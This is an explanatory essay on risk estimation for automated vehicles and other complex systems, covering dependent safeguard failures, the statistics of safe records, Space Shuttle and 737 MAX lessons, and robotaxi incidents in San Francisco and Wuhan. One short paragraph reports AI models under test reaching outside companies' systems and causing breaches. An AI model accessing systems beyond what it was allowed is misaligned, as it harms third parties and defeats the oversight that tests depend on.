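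One of the fuel-tank studies made some errors that raised its risk estimate and others that lowered it. It assumed that the automatic gauging system would fail 0.5 times a year, which Chambers and colleagues thought too cautious. Replacing this with 0.1, roughly the lowest rate that the relevant standard allows for such a system, reduces the total frequency of the four starting events from 0.95 to 0.55 per year. But the study also took credit for staff training and for the fire alarm and emergency procedures. Neither is appropriate in a LOPA, and together they made the result ten times lower. With the lower failure rate and without these credits, the estimated risk is almost six times the original. The study also counted the gauge's failure as a starting event and then credited the gauge's alarms as a protection layer. Correcting that error would raise the estimate further.

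Errors can cancel by chance. If the shuttle's shared supply failed on two demands in a million, the missing brake failures would add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same amount as the duplicate accidents. The total of 8 × 10⁻⁷ would be correct, but brake failures would appear to account for one-eighth of the risk instead of three-eighths. A reviewer who removed only the duplicates would lower the total to 6 × 10⁻⁷, making it wrong.

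### When the dependence is unknown

A developer often knows how often each safeguard fails but has no data on how often they fail together. If the two failure probabilities are p and q, the joint probability always lies within these limits:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

The upper limit holds because the two safeguards cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. The lower limit is above zero only when p and q add up to more than 1, in which case the failures must overlap by at least p + q − 1.

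| Failure probability of each safeguard | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

For reliable safeguards, the range is too wide to be of much use. If the developer knows only that each brake fails once in 1,000 demands, the frequency of the third scenario could be anything from zero to 10⁻⁴ per hour. The fleet of 100 shuttles could then have between zero and 50 such events a year, compared with one every 20 years if the brakes fail independently.

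Unknown overlap between accident scenarios is much less serious. The combined frequency of the first two scenarios must be at least 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the larger of their two frequencies, and at most 7 × 10⁻⁷, their sum. If each row is correct, the developer can add the rows and get a result less than twice the true figure.

Even partial knowledge of how the safeguards depend on each other narrows the range. If the developer knows that the shared supply fails on 0.0002 of demands, the probability that both brakes fail lies between 0.0002 and 0.001, or 10 to 50 harmful events a year across the fleet. To lower the upper limit, the developer has to show that some failures are not shared. If it shows that half of each brake's failures come from wear that affects each brake independently, the limit falls to about 0.0005, or 25 events a year.

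## Why is the risk estimate least reliable early in deployment?

When the driverless shuttle first carries passengers, its risk figure rests almost entirely on analysis. Any hazard or shared cause that the developer missed has had little time to show up in operation. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) describes the same problem in spaceflight, where gaps in a risk model matter most early in a system's life, when real-world data are sparse.

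### What a clean record can prove

Suppose harmful events occur at random at an average rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). If that probability is below 5%, a developer with a clean record can reject r as too high. The highest rate that survives this test is the 95% upper bound:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The driverless shuttle's developer claims 8 × 10⁻⁷ harmful events per hour. Even a spotless record supports that claim very slowly.

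| Hours without a harmful event | Upper bound, per hour | Compared with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (a test programme) | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 375 times higher |
| 500,000 (one year with 100 shuttles) | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 times higher |
| 3.75 million (seven and a half years) | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Equal |

The true rate may be far below the bound. But even if the claimed rate is exactly right, the developer probably won't achieve the result in the last row, 3.75 million hours without a harmful event. A fleet with that rate should expect three harmful events in that time and has only a 5% chance of having none. One event raises the bound from 3/n to 4.7/n, and three raise it to 7.8/n.

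In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to deaths on American roads, which then occurred at a rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

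No company had driven close to that distance at the time. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total was 127 million in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), so more than half of the miles were driven in the following nine months. This mileage does not complete Kalra and Paddock's test, because Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, which the national death rate includes.

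The record is now long enough to be informative about serious injuries and deaths combined. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer such crashes (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. With three crashes, the upper bound on the rate is 7.8 crashes over 271.3 million miles, or 0.029 per million miles, about one-seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

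Individual cities have much shorter records. Waymo had none of these crashes in three areas, so it lists a 100% reduction for each, but the three results are not equally strong. The last two columns below are calculated from Waymo's mileage and human crash rates.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Human rate, per million miles | Waymo's upper bound, per million miles | Chance that an average human driver would also have had none |
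|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 15% |

Waymo's lack of serious crashes in Atlanta does not by itself rule out a serious-crash rate higher than that of human drivers. Crashes with any reported injury are more common, so they give better evidence there. Waymo's rate for these is 0.81 per million miles, compared with 6.44 for human drivers.

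Waymo compiles these figures itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and its methods have passed peer review. The comparison cannot adjust for time of day, and the cities have no appreciable snowfall. Analysts have raised another limit, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The larger difficulty for a safety case is that the developer must decide before release whether a new version is safe enough, whereas Waymo describes its crash data as a check after deployment. For a first release, the developer must make that decision without any such record.

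### Dependence takes longer to measure

The developer can learn about shared causes only from failures, and good components rarely fail. Suppose the main brakes in the shuttle fleet have failed 20 times, and the backup has worked every time. If the beta factor is b, the chance of that result is (1 − b)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives b = 0.14, so as many as 14% of main-brake failures could still have a cause that also disables the backup. The third scenario in the risk table, in which both brakes fail, could then occur 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, 140 times the developer's figure.

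That calculation counts only main brake failures. If the 20 failures included both main and backup brake failures, beta could be as high as 24%, because each shared event would count as two failures.

With a failure rate of one in 1,000 and 50,000 emergency stops a year, the fleet should see about 50 main-brake failures a year.

| Main-brake failures, none of them shared | Approximate time for the fleet | Highest beta consistent with the record |
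|---|---|---|
| 1 | One week | 95% |
| 20 | Five months | 14% |
| 50 | One year | 6% |
| 300 | Six years | 1% |
| 3,000 | 60 years | 0.1% |

Even a beta of 0.1% doubles the frequency of the third scenario. If engineers made each brake ten times more reliable, every period in the table would be ten times longer. The developer would also have to check whether the brakes had been exposed to the shared causes of failure. A record from April to September provides no evidence about the effect of salt water from winter roads.

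### How far off the Space Shuttle's estimates were

NASA's Space Shuttle is one of the few systems with a long enough history for anyone to check what the first risk estimates left out. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the programme's final risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to recalculate the risk at important points from the first flight onwards. The model was a probabilistic risk assessment, which adds up accident scenarios much as the driverless shuttle's table does, but on a far larger scale.

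In hindsight, the chance of losing the crew on the Space Shuttle's first flight, in 1981, was about 1 in 12. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* compares hindsight figures like this one with analysts' estimates over the years.

| Date of estimate | Basis | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
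| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1983 | The same approach with more use of data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | Risk assessment covering some systems and flight phases | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full risk assessments | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 |

The later rows describe a safer vehicle, so only the first two can fairly be compared with 1 in 12. The 1982 estimate was too low by a factor of 80 to 800, and the 1983 estimate by a factor of about three.

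Benjamin and colleagues then tried to separate known risk from unknown and underappreciated risk, NASA's term for scenarios that analysts had missed or misjudged. The Space Shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986 after hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets. *Columbia* broke up on its return in 2003 because insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. To estimate what an analyst would have calculated without those accidents, the team replaced the model's early values for booster failure and launch debris with its much lower present-day values of 1 in 940 and 1 in 1,500. That cuts the total estimated risk for the first flight from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42.

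Just before *Challenger*'s last launch, the 25th flight of the programme, the total risk was about five times the known risk, so the completeness factor was about 20%. Before the 87th flight, the total risk was still about three times the known risk.

These ratios depend on substituting present-day values, which describe boosters and foam that NASA had redesigned after the accidents. An analyst in 1981 might have arrived at quite different numbers. The hindsight total also comes from a model rather than a count. If every flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would have been only 8%. NASA may have been lucky, or analysts who knew how the two vehicles were lost may have overestimated the probability of those scenarios.

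Before the shuttle accidents, engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle. Benjamin and colleagues therefore class both hazards as underappreciated rather than unknown. John Shannon, the shuttle programme's manager, was too generous when he said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time" (*Florida Today* interview, quoted by Pearlman (2011) in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*). A longer hazard list would not have helped, because both hazards were already on it and their risk had been underestimated.

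### Rockets, reactors and other machines

Rockets fail often enough that their failures can be counted directly. Benjamin and colleagues collected the records of 19 families of launch vehicle from 1957 to 1999. Fifteen of these families had at least five launches, and 21 of their combined first 75 flights (five per family) failed, or 28%. The failure rate over all launches of all 19 families was about 7%.

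The fourfold drop is partly an effect of averaging. Each rocket family contributes five flights to the early figure, but the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets contribute 1,573 of the 3,665 launches in the overall figure. Reliable rockets also stay in service longer, so they count for more. If each family with more than five launches gets equal weight, the failure rate still falls by a factor of three, from 27% in the first five flights to about 9% afterwards.

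Early success was also a poor predictor of later reliability for individual rocket models. The Ukrainian Zenit had no failures in its first five launches but five in the next 25.

The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear power, put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents with core melting, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two occurred within about the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000, or ten times the prediction.

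If the study's figure had been right, the chance of three or more accidents by 2012 would have been about 4%. The figure was therefore probably too low, but three accidents are too few to show precisely how far off it was. The factor of ten is even less certain, because it comes from a period chosen to include two known accidents. The comparison also applies an American estimate to reactors everywhere, including the Soviet design at Chernobyl. The causes of the accidents are more informative than the ratio. The study had not considered how poor control-room instruments could mislead operators, as they did at Three Mile Island. The Chernobyl accident began with operators taking harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the period did not cover.

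Engineers have also measured reliability growth, the fall in a product's failure rate between its introduction and maturity. Early studies of electrical and aircraft equipment found initial failure rates up to 12 times the mature rate. For American army systems such as helicopters, missiles and radar, the factor was up to six. Benjamin and colleagues halve both figures because they assume that better technology accounts for a factor of two of the improvement, as it roughly did for known risks on the Space Shuttle.

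| System | Early total risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | About 10 |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Hydro-mechanical equipment | Up to about 6 |
| Space Shuttle, before flight 25 | About 5 |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 |
| Army systems | Up to about 3 |
| Delta rocket | About 1 |

"Known risk" means something different in each row. Most of the rocket programmes had no risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk from how the failure rate fell over time. They estimated the initial failure rate from the number of launches it took to reach ten failures, which was 19 for Atlas. They acknowledge that other analysts obtained significantly different initial rates from the same data, some higher and some lower.

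The table supports the conclusion that early estimates for several very different technologies missed more risk than they included. It does not justify applying a factor of five to a driverless shuttle, because most of the evidence comes from spaceflight, where each flight puts extreme loads on a vehicle that cannot simply stop when something goes wrong.

### Why Delta had almost no gap

Atlas first flew in 1958 and Delta in 1960, so both belong to the same early period of rocketry. Atlas failed in three of its first five launches and Delta in one. The main difference was in their ancestry. Delta's engineers started from Thor, an existing rocket that had failed in five of ten launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor's failures had already exposed most of the hidden problems. (One sentence in Benjamin and colleagues' paper calls Atlas initially more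 reliable than Delta. It contradicts their data and is probably a slip.)

Novelty explains the difference between Atlas and Delta better than age, which should have given Delta a gap similar to that of Atlas. But the programmes also differed in their priorities: Atlas was under moderately strong time pressure, while Delta's stated aim was to be more reliable than Thor. One method for estimating human error, cited in the paper, multiplies the chance of a mistake by five when people are continually short of time.

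A system based on a proven design can still have a large gap between its estimated and actual risk. Engineers based the Space Shuttle's launch system largely on the Titan rocket and tested its new features extensively before the first flight. Its underappreciated risks came from interactions between parts, such as foam from the fuel tank striking the wing. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) explains that tests of separate subsystems tend to miss such interactions, and that testing the complete vehicle in real conditions costs too much to do often. In a driverless shuttle built on a familiar minibus, the brakes and doors might be well understood, but the driving software and its connections to everything else would not be.

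### How use reveals hidden hazards

Benjamin and colleagues find that total risk fell by half in about 40 flights for all four launch systems they fitted. They attribute this to each programme's policy of removing the cause of a failure as soon as it appeared.

An invented example shows the effect of such a policy. Suppose the driverless shuttle starts with 111 hidden hazards. One produces a dangerous event every 1,000 hours on average, ten produce one every 100,000 hours each, and 100 produce one every ten million hours each. Engineers fix each hazard perfectly the first time it appears. A hazard with rate r has a probability of e^(−rt) of remaining unseen after t hours, so the expected remaining risk is:

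remaining risk = sum of r × e^(−rt) over all the hazards

| Hours driven | Dangerous events per hour from hidden hazards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 500,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 million | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The risk falls by more than 90% in the first 10,000 hours because the most frequent hazard soon appears. After 500,000 hours, it has fallen by 99%, but about 95 of the 100 rare hazards remain. The next 4.5 million hours reduce the remaining risk by only about 40%. An estimate made before the first hour can therefore be very wrong, and operators of a mature system can still encounter new hazards.

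Hamlin found that the Space Shuttle's risk fell in steps rather than along a smooth curve, and that it did not improve appreciably during the first 25 flights. By contrast, the curve that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to the same history starts at 13%, well above the 1 in 12 (about 8%) estimated for the first flight, and falls by more than a third by flight 25. Risk fell most after the accidents, by about 40% after *Challenger* and 35% after *Columbia*. Flying alone did little to reduce it until NASA understood which problems mattered and fixed them.

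The figure of 40 flights has no obvious equivalent on the road, where a fleet of shuttles could make 40 trips in a morning. The fleet's engineers could also learn from near misses and awkward stops, which are far more common than collisions, but only if somebody records and investigates them.

### What makes a system new again

A developer can keep the same vehicle, name and safety case and still lose much of the value of its record by changing something.

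Software is the part of a system that changes most often. In July 1984, more than five weeks before a Space Shuttle flight, engineers found that the flight computers could send commands with the wrong timing to the unit that separated the boosters and fuel tank from the orbiter. Orr, who worked on the software, traces the error to changes that had accumulated since the first flight in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015). He puts the chance of the bad timing at one in six for that mission. The engineers expected the hardware to tolerate it, but a hurried test in late August, just before the scheduled launch, showed that it would not, and NASA delayed the flight to correct the software. No earlier flight had been exposed to the error, so their success was no evidence that the new version was safe.

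Physical changes can have the same effect. After the Space Shuttle had been flying for more than 15 years, NASA stopped using Freon to apply its foam. More debris then struck the orbiter, and total risk, as estimated in hindsight, rose by about 80%.

After an update, the driverless shuttle's developer could count only the hours driven with the new version. If there were 100,000 such hours without a harmful event, the upper bound would be 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, even if earlier versions had driven millions of hours. Counting only the new hours is too strict for a change to the passenger display but may be right for a new obstacle detector. To count earlier hours as well, the developer must argue that the update cannot affect the hazards in question, and that argument could be wrong.

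Moving to a new city changes the operating domain. Waymo's results over 271 million miles cannot establish how its cars would handle streets deep in snow, because they come from places with almost no snow. The shuttle could have a smaller version of the same problem if it moved from a town with wide streets to one with a market.

Growth of the fleet is easier to overlook, because the risk per vehicle-hour may stay the same. But vehicle-hours are the wrong measure of experience for hazards that affect all vehicles at once. A hundred shuttles may drive 500,000 hours in a year, but they experience only one year of the town's power cuts, storms and network failures. If no town-wide failure occurred in that year, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is three a year. A larger fleet adds vehicle-hours faster, but not calendar time. It also has more vehicles on the road when a town-wide failure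 occurs, and a control room that can handle calls from five stopped shuttles may not be able to handle calls from 500.

### Why borrowed failure data may mislead

A new system has no failure history, so analysts have to borrow failure rates from older systems. Each rate applies to a part under particular conditions, and the new system may use the part differently. A brake actuator from a delivery van might last for years in ordinary driving but wear out sooner on a shuttle that stops every 300 metres. The borrowed rate also reflects the van operator's inspections, which the shuttle's operator may not repeat. These differences affect dependence between failures as well as individual failure rates, as the mismatch between the shuttle's power-supply failures and its borrowed beta showed.

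A crash rate measured in one city can be a poor predictor of the rate in another, even when the technology stays the same. Human drivers have 6.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so San Francisco looks 2.7 times as dangerous. If Waymo had known only its own San Francisco rate, 0.67, and scaled it by the human ratio, it would have predicted a rate of 0.25 in Los Angeles. Its actual rate there is 0.86, more than three times as high. That is still far below the human rate, but the conditions that are hard for Waymo's cars evidently differ from those that are hard for people. Differences in how the two cities report human crashes could explain part of the error.

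Borrowed data can also omit a kind of failure. Understanding AI, a newsletter, examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably one in which a wheel came off. An analyst who assumed the vehicle was mechanically reliable and studied only the driving software would have missed this kind of failure.

### The danger of a long quiet period

Safe operation makes it less likely that the system has frequent hidden hazards, as in the example with 111 hazards, but it is not evidence about rare ones or a reason to be less careful.

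By January 1986, the Space Shuttle had flown safely 24 times. That record alone puts an upper bound of about 1 in 9 on the risk of losing a vehicle per flight, so it could not rule out even the high risk that analysts later calculated. Yet the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, found that managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, a shuttle could be launched every day for 300 years with an expected loss of one vehicle.

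Feynman also found that the standards for approving a flight had slowly become less strict. NASA often accepted a known weakness because earlier flights had survived it. Each success made the next exception easier to justify, even though those flights may have come close to failing. Benjamin and colleagues name overconfidence from past successes as a main reason NASA underestimated the risks from both O-rings and foam.

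The pattern returned after *Challenger*, when the Space Shuttle completed 87 flights before the loss of *Columbia*. Those flights alone support an upper bound of about 1 in 30 on the risk of loss per flight, but the most optimistic risk assessment, 1 in 234, dates from that period. Software errors also stayed hidden during runs of safe flights. Orr reports that the main flight software still contained more than 300 undiscovered errors when *Challenger* was lost, and that engineers kept finding them for the next 25 years. Most posed no danger to the crew, but engineers could not tell from a record of safe flights which ones did.

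## What have failures of deployed systems shown?

NASA could check its early estimates for the Space Shuttle because it had both the analyses and a record of the accidents. When an automated vehicle fails in public, outsiders usually see only the failure. To learn whether the developer missed a hazard, overlooked a dependency or overestimated a safeguard, they also need to know what it had assumed. Official inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, obtained that information.

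### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a new software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It acted when a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar sequence on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

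The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, found that Boeing had considered the hazard of MCAS acting when it should not, and had rated it "major" in normal flight. Under usual aviation practice, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion. In rating the hazard, Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the tail moving, correct it and, if necessary, switch off the electric motor that drove it. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by reproducing the tail's movement, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause it.

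On the real aircraft, a faulty sensor also set off the control column's stall-warning shaker and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The fault that pilots had to respond to therefore made the right response harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours and that crews mishandle one in 1,000 simple tail faults. Multiplying these rates gives one lost aircraft in 100 million hours. If the extra warnings raise the crews' failure rate to one in ten, the loss rate becomes one in a million hours, which is a hundred times higher.

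Boeing also relied on the crew to correct every MCAS activation. Indonesia's accident investigators reported that the company had therefore judged repeated activations no more dangerous than a single one. But if the chances are independent, a crew with a 99% chance of correcting each activation has only an 82% chance of correcting 20 in a row, and fatigue would lower that further.

Boeing had some evidence against its assumption about pilots. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to the US House transportation committee's final report in 2020. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the most it could move the stabilizer in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the certification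 documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. A reviewer at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, would have had to piece together a full description of it from separate documents.

The committee reported that, after the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the uncorrected design could cause as many as 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software change, and reminded pilots how to respond. It was again relying on pilots to correct the problem, the safeguard that had failed on the Lion Air flight.

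Investigators can therefore conclude with some confidence that Boeing had listed the hazard but underestimated its severity because it had missed a dependency between the sensor and the crew.

### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic signals. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this check out of caution during its early deployment, and that the check had worked in smaller outages.

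The timeline below combines two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. One is from Waymo (2026). The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), was filed on behalf of the agency and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
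| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, where a Waymo car blocks a unit sent to join them |
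| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car on average, that lasted at least two minutes and in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to move the car in the rest, which the city puts at up to 64. A summary of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, gives at least 63, but wrongly describes the stops as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis".

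Waymo also reports crossing more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. That is about one long stop for every four or five crossings, but this ratio is not a failure rate, because some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The figures also don't include how long each stop lasted, so a two-minute wait in a side street counts the same as a half-hour blockage in front of an ambulance.

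A queue of this kind can build up quickly. Suppose 100 driverless shuttles share two remote operators, who each need one minute per request and so can answer 120 an hour between them. On an ordinary day, the shuttles send 50 requests an hour and hardly ever wait. In a blackout, every moving shuttle reaches ten dark junctions an hour and asks for confirmation at a quarter of them, so the fleet begins by sending 250 requests an hour. The queue grows until so many shuttles have stopped that the others send only as many requests as the operators can answer:

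2.5 requests per hour × number still moving = 120, so 48 are still moving

The other 52 shuttles stand still, each waiting about 26 minutes. If the shuttles instead sent requests at one junction in ten, the two operators would receive 100 requests an hour and could keep up.

Records from ordinary days would make these operators look very reliable. If they were slow only during one five-hour blackout a year, they would be slow for less than 0.06% of the year. A developer who used that figure as the chance of a late answer at a dark signal would greatly underestimate the risk, because widespread dark signals cause the late answers. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. That number does not show how many were on duty that evening, or how many cars in other cities they were also helping. At the hearing, the company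 declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

The overload also affected the next safeguard, a telephone line that emergency services can use to ask Waymo to move a car. City dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers already had about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is poorly suited to that.

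The telephone line had failed before. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency centre was active, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The incident was an early sign that a busier day could cause worse problems.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. Officials think these counts are too low, because staff put helping people ahead of paperwork. They also acknowledge that the cars' effect is hard to separate from that of the blackout, which would have jammed the streets anyway. The delayed ambulance is firmer evidence of the cars' effect, because the city recorded a stopped car as the cause.

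Waymo's list of hazards clearly included dark traffic signals, as the cars had a procedure for them. The procedure seems to have relied on remote staff being available to each car, but a large blackout made hundreds of cars need the same staff at once. The safeguard therefore had a hidden dependency and received more credit than it deserved. Power cuts are common, and a group of robotaxis had already blocked a street in the city in 2022, yet Waymo describes the event as a "novel challenge".

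Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden rises in these requests, and can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a second check at some junctions, so crossing safely depends more on each car's own software. Because every car in an area now receives the same instruction, a mistaken one would affect them all.

### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

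On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more (Reuters, 2026). The Next Web (2026) describes cars standing in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides.

Some passengers were stuck for more than half an hour. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the app still showed their trips as normal and that customer service was unreachable for long periods. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes waits of hours. Police said nobody was hurt, although videos online showed cars hit from behind. *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (ChinaEVHome, 2026) reports that the authorities ruled that both sides shared liability in the case of one driver who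 came upon a stopped robotaxi.

The cause is uncertain. EVMagz reported that police blamed a "system failure", that customer service staff spoke of network abnormalities, and that Baidu had made no official statement on the cause. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) quotes industry analysts who suspected either a fault in communication with Baidu's remote servers or a flaw in the software. Either could have triggered a "safe stop". These are informed guesses made within two days of the event, and the popular explanation that the cars lost contact with the servers remains unconfirmed.

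So many cars stopped at once that the stops must have had a shared cause, such as a failure in a network, server or piece of software that all the cars depended on. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each one breaks down for an hour in every 1,000 hours of driving. If the breakdowns were independent, about one car would be out of action at any moment, and the chance of 100 at once would be negligible.

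Stopping is a reasonable response for one car that can no longer drive safely. Other drivers go round it, and a recovery crew soon arrives. But the harm grows faster than the number of cars. Suppose a city has five crews, and each needs 30 minutes to reach and move a car. A single stopped car blocks its lane for half an hour. If 100 cars stop at once, the crews have to work through 20 rounds, and the last five cars wait ten hours:

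total obstruction = 5 cars × 0.5 hours × (1 + 2 + ... + 20) = 525 car-hours

Stopping a hundred times as many cars at once causes 1,050 times as much obstruction. If each car had stopped on a different day, the total would have been only 50 car-hours. ChinaEVHome reported that the real cars in Wuhan were driving again by the next morning, but TechNode described a citywide suspension followed by a gradual return.

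Stopped cars can also block the other routes that make a single stop tolerable. Suppose an ambulance has three routes to a hospital, and on an ordinary day each has a 1% chance of being blocked by a robotaxi. If the blockages are independent, the chance that all three routes are blocked is one in a million on an ordinary day, and about 22% during a mass stoppage that raises the chance for each route to 60%.

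TechNode adds that the safe stop may not have been designed for large-scale failures. If so, the Wuhan incident involved a missing fleet-level hazard as well as a hidden dependency. But Baidu may have considered a mass stoppage and judged it too rare to matter, and the reports don't establish which is true. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reported that China later paused new licences for such vehicles.

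### Tests with a shared contractor

Separate companies can depend on the same supplier. In 2026, AI models under test reached the systems of outside companies, and two of the developers had used the same contractor. One developer, Anthropic, disclosed in July that breaches had occurred at three organisations during tests that had been set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. A safety case should not treat the two developers' testing arrangements as independent without checking which staff, tools and settings they shared, although the shared contractor does not prove that the incidents had one cause.

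### School buses and roadworks

The stoppages involved many cars at once, but Waymo has also had trouble with situations that one car meets alone. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026) reports that people in Austin and Atlanta saw Waymo cars illegally pass stopped school buses. In December 2025, the company said it would carry out a voluntary software recall through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator. Such a recall can mean a software update rather than a trip to a garage. The cars continued to pass buses illegally after an update, and Waymo refused to halt operations around schools. Streetsblog campaigns for safer streets and is critical of the company, so its account may be less favourable than the regulator's.

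Waymo very likely knew that a stopped school bus was a hazard, since American drivers have to learn the rule about stopping for them and the buses are large and brightly marked. The hazard was probably on the company's list, but Waymo misjudged how often its cars would get it wrong. A list can also name a hazard but omit the specific form that matters. Waymo's may have included "school bus" but not the particular situation that confused the software. Two hypothetical examples are a bus partly hidden by traffic and one that extends its stop sign as the car draws level.

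The failed update is more worrying, because it suggests that the engineers had not fully understood the problem when they released it. Suppose the cars had wrongly passed one stopped school bus in every 200. To show with 95% confidence that an update had brought the rate below that, the company would need about 600 encounters in a row without a violation, so a few good days on the roads around a school would be very weak evidence. Cars also meet few stopped school buses during the summer holiday, so miles driven then would add little evidence.

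Waymo's good overall crash record is not enough to answer this question either. A car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody, so the error appears in the crash figures only when a child steps out in front of the car. Here, counting violations gives a much earlier warning than counting injuries.

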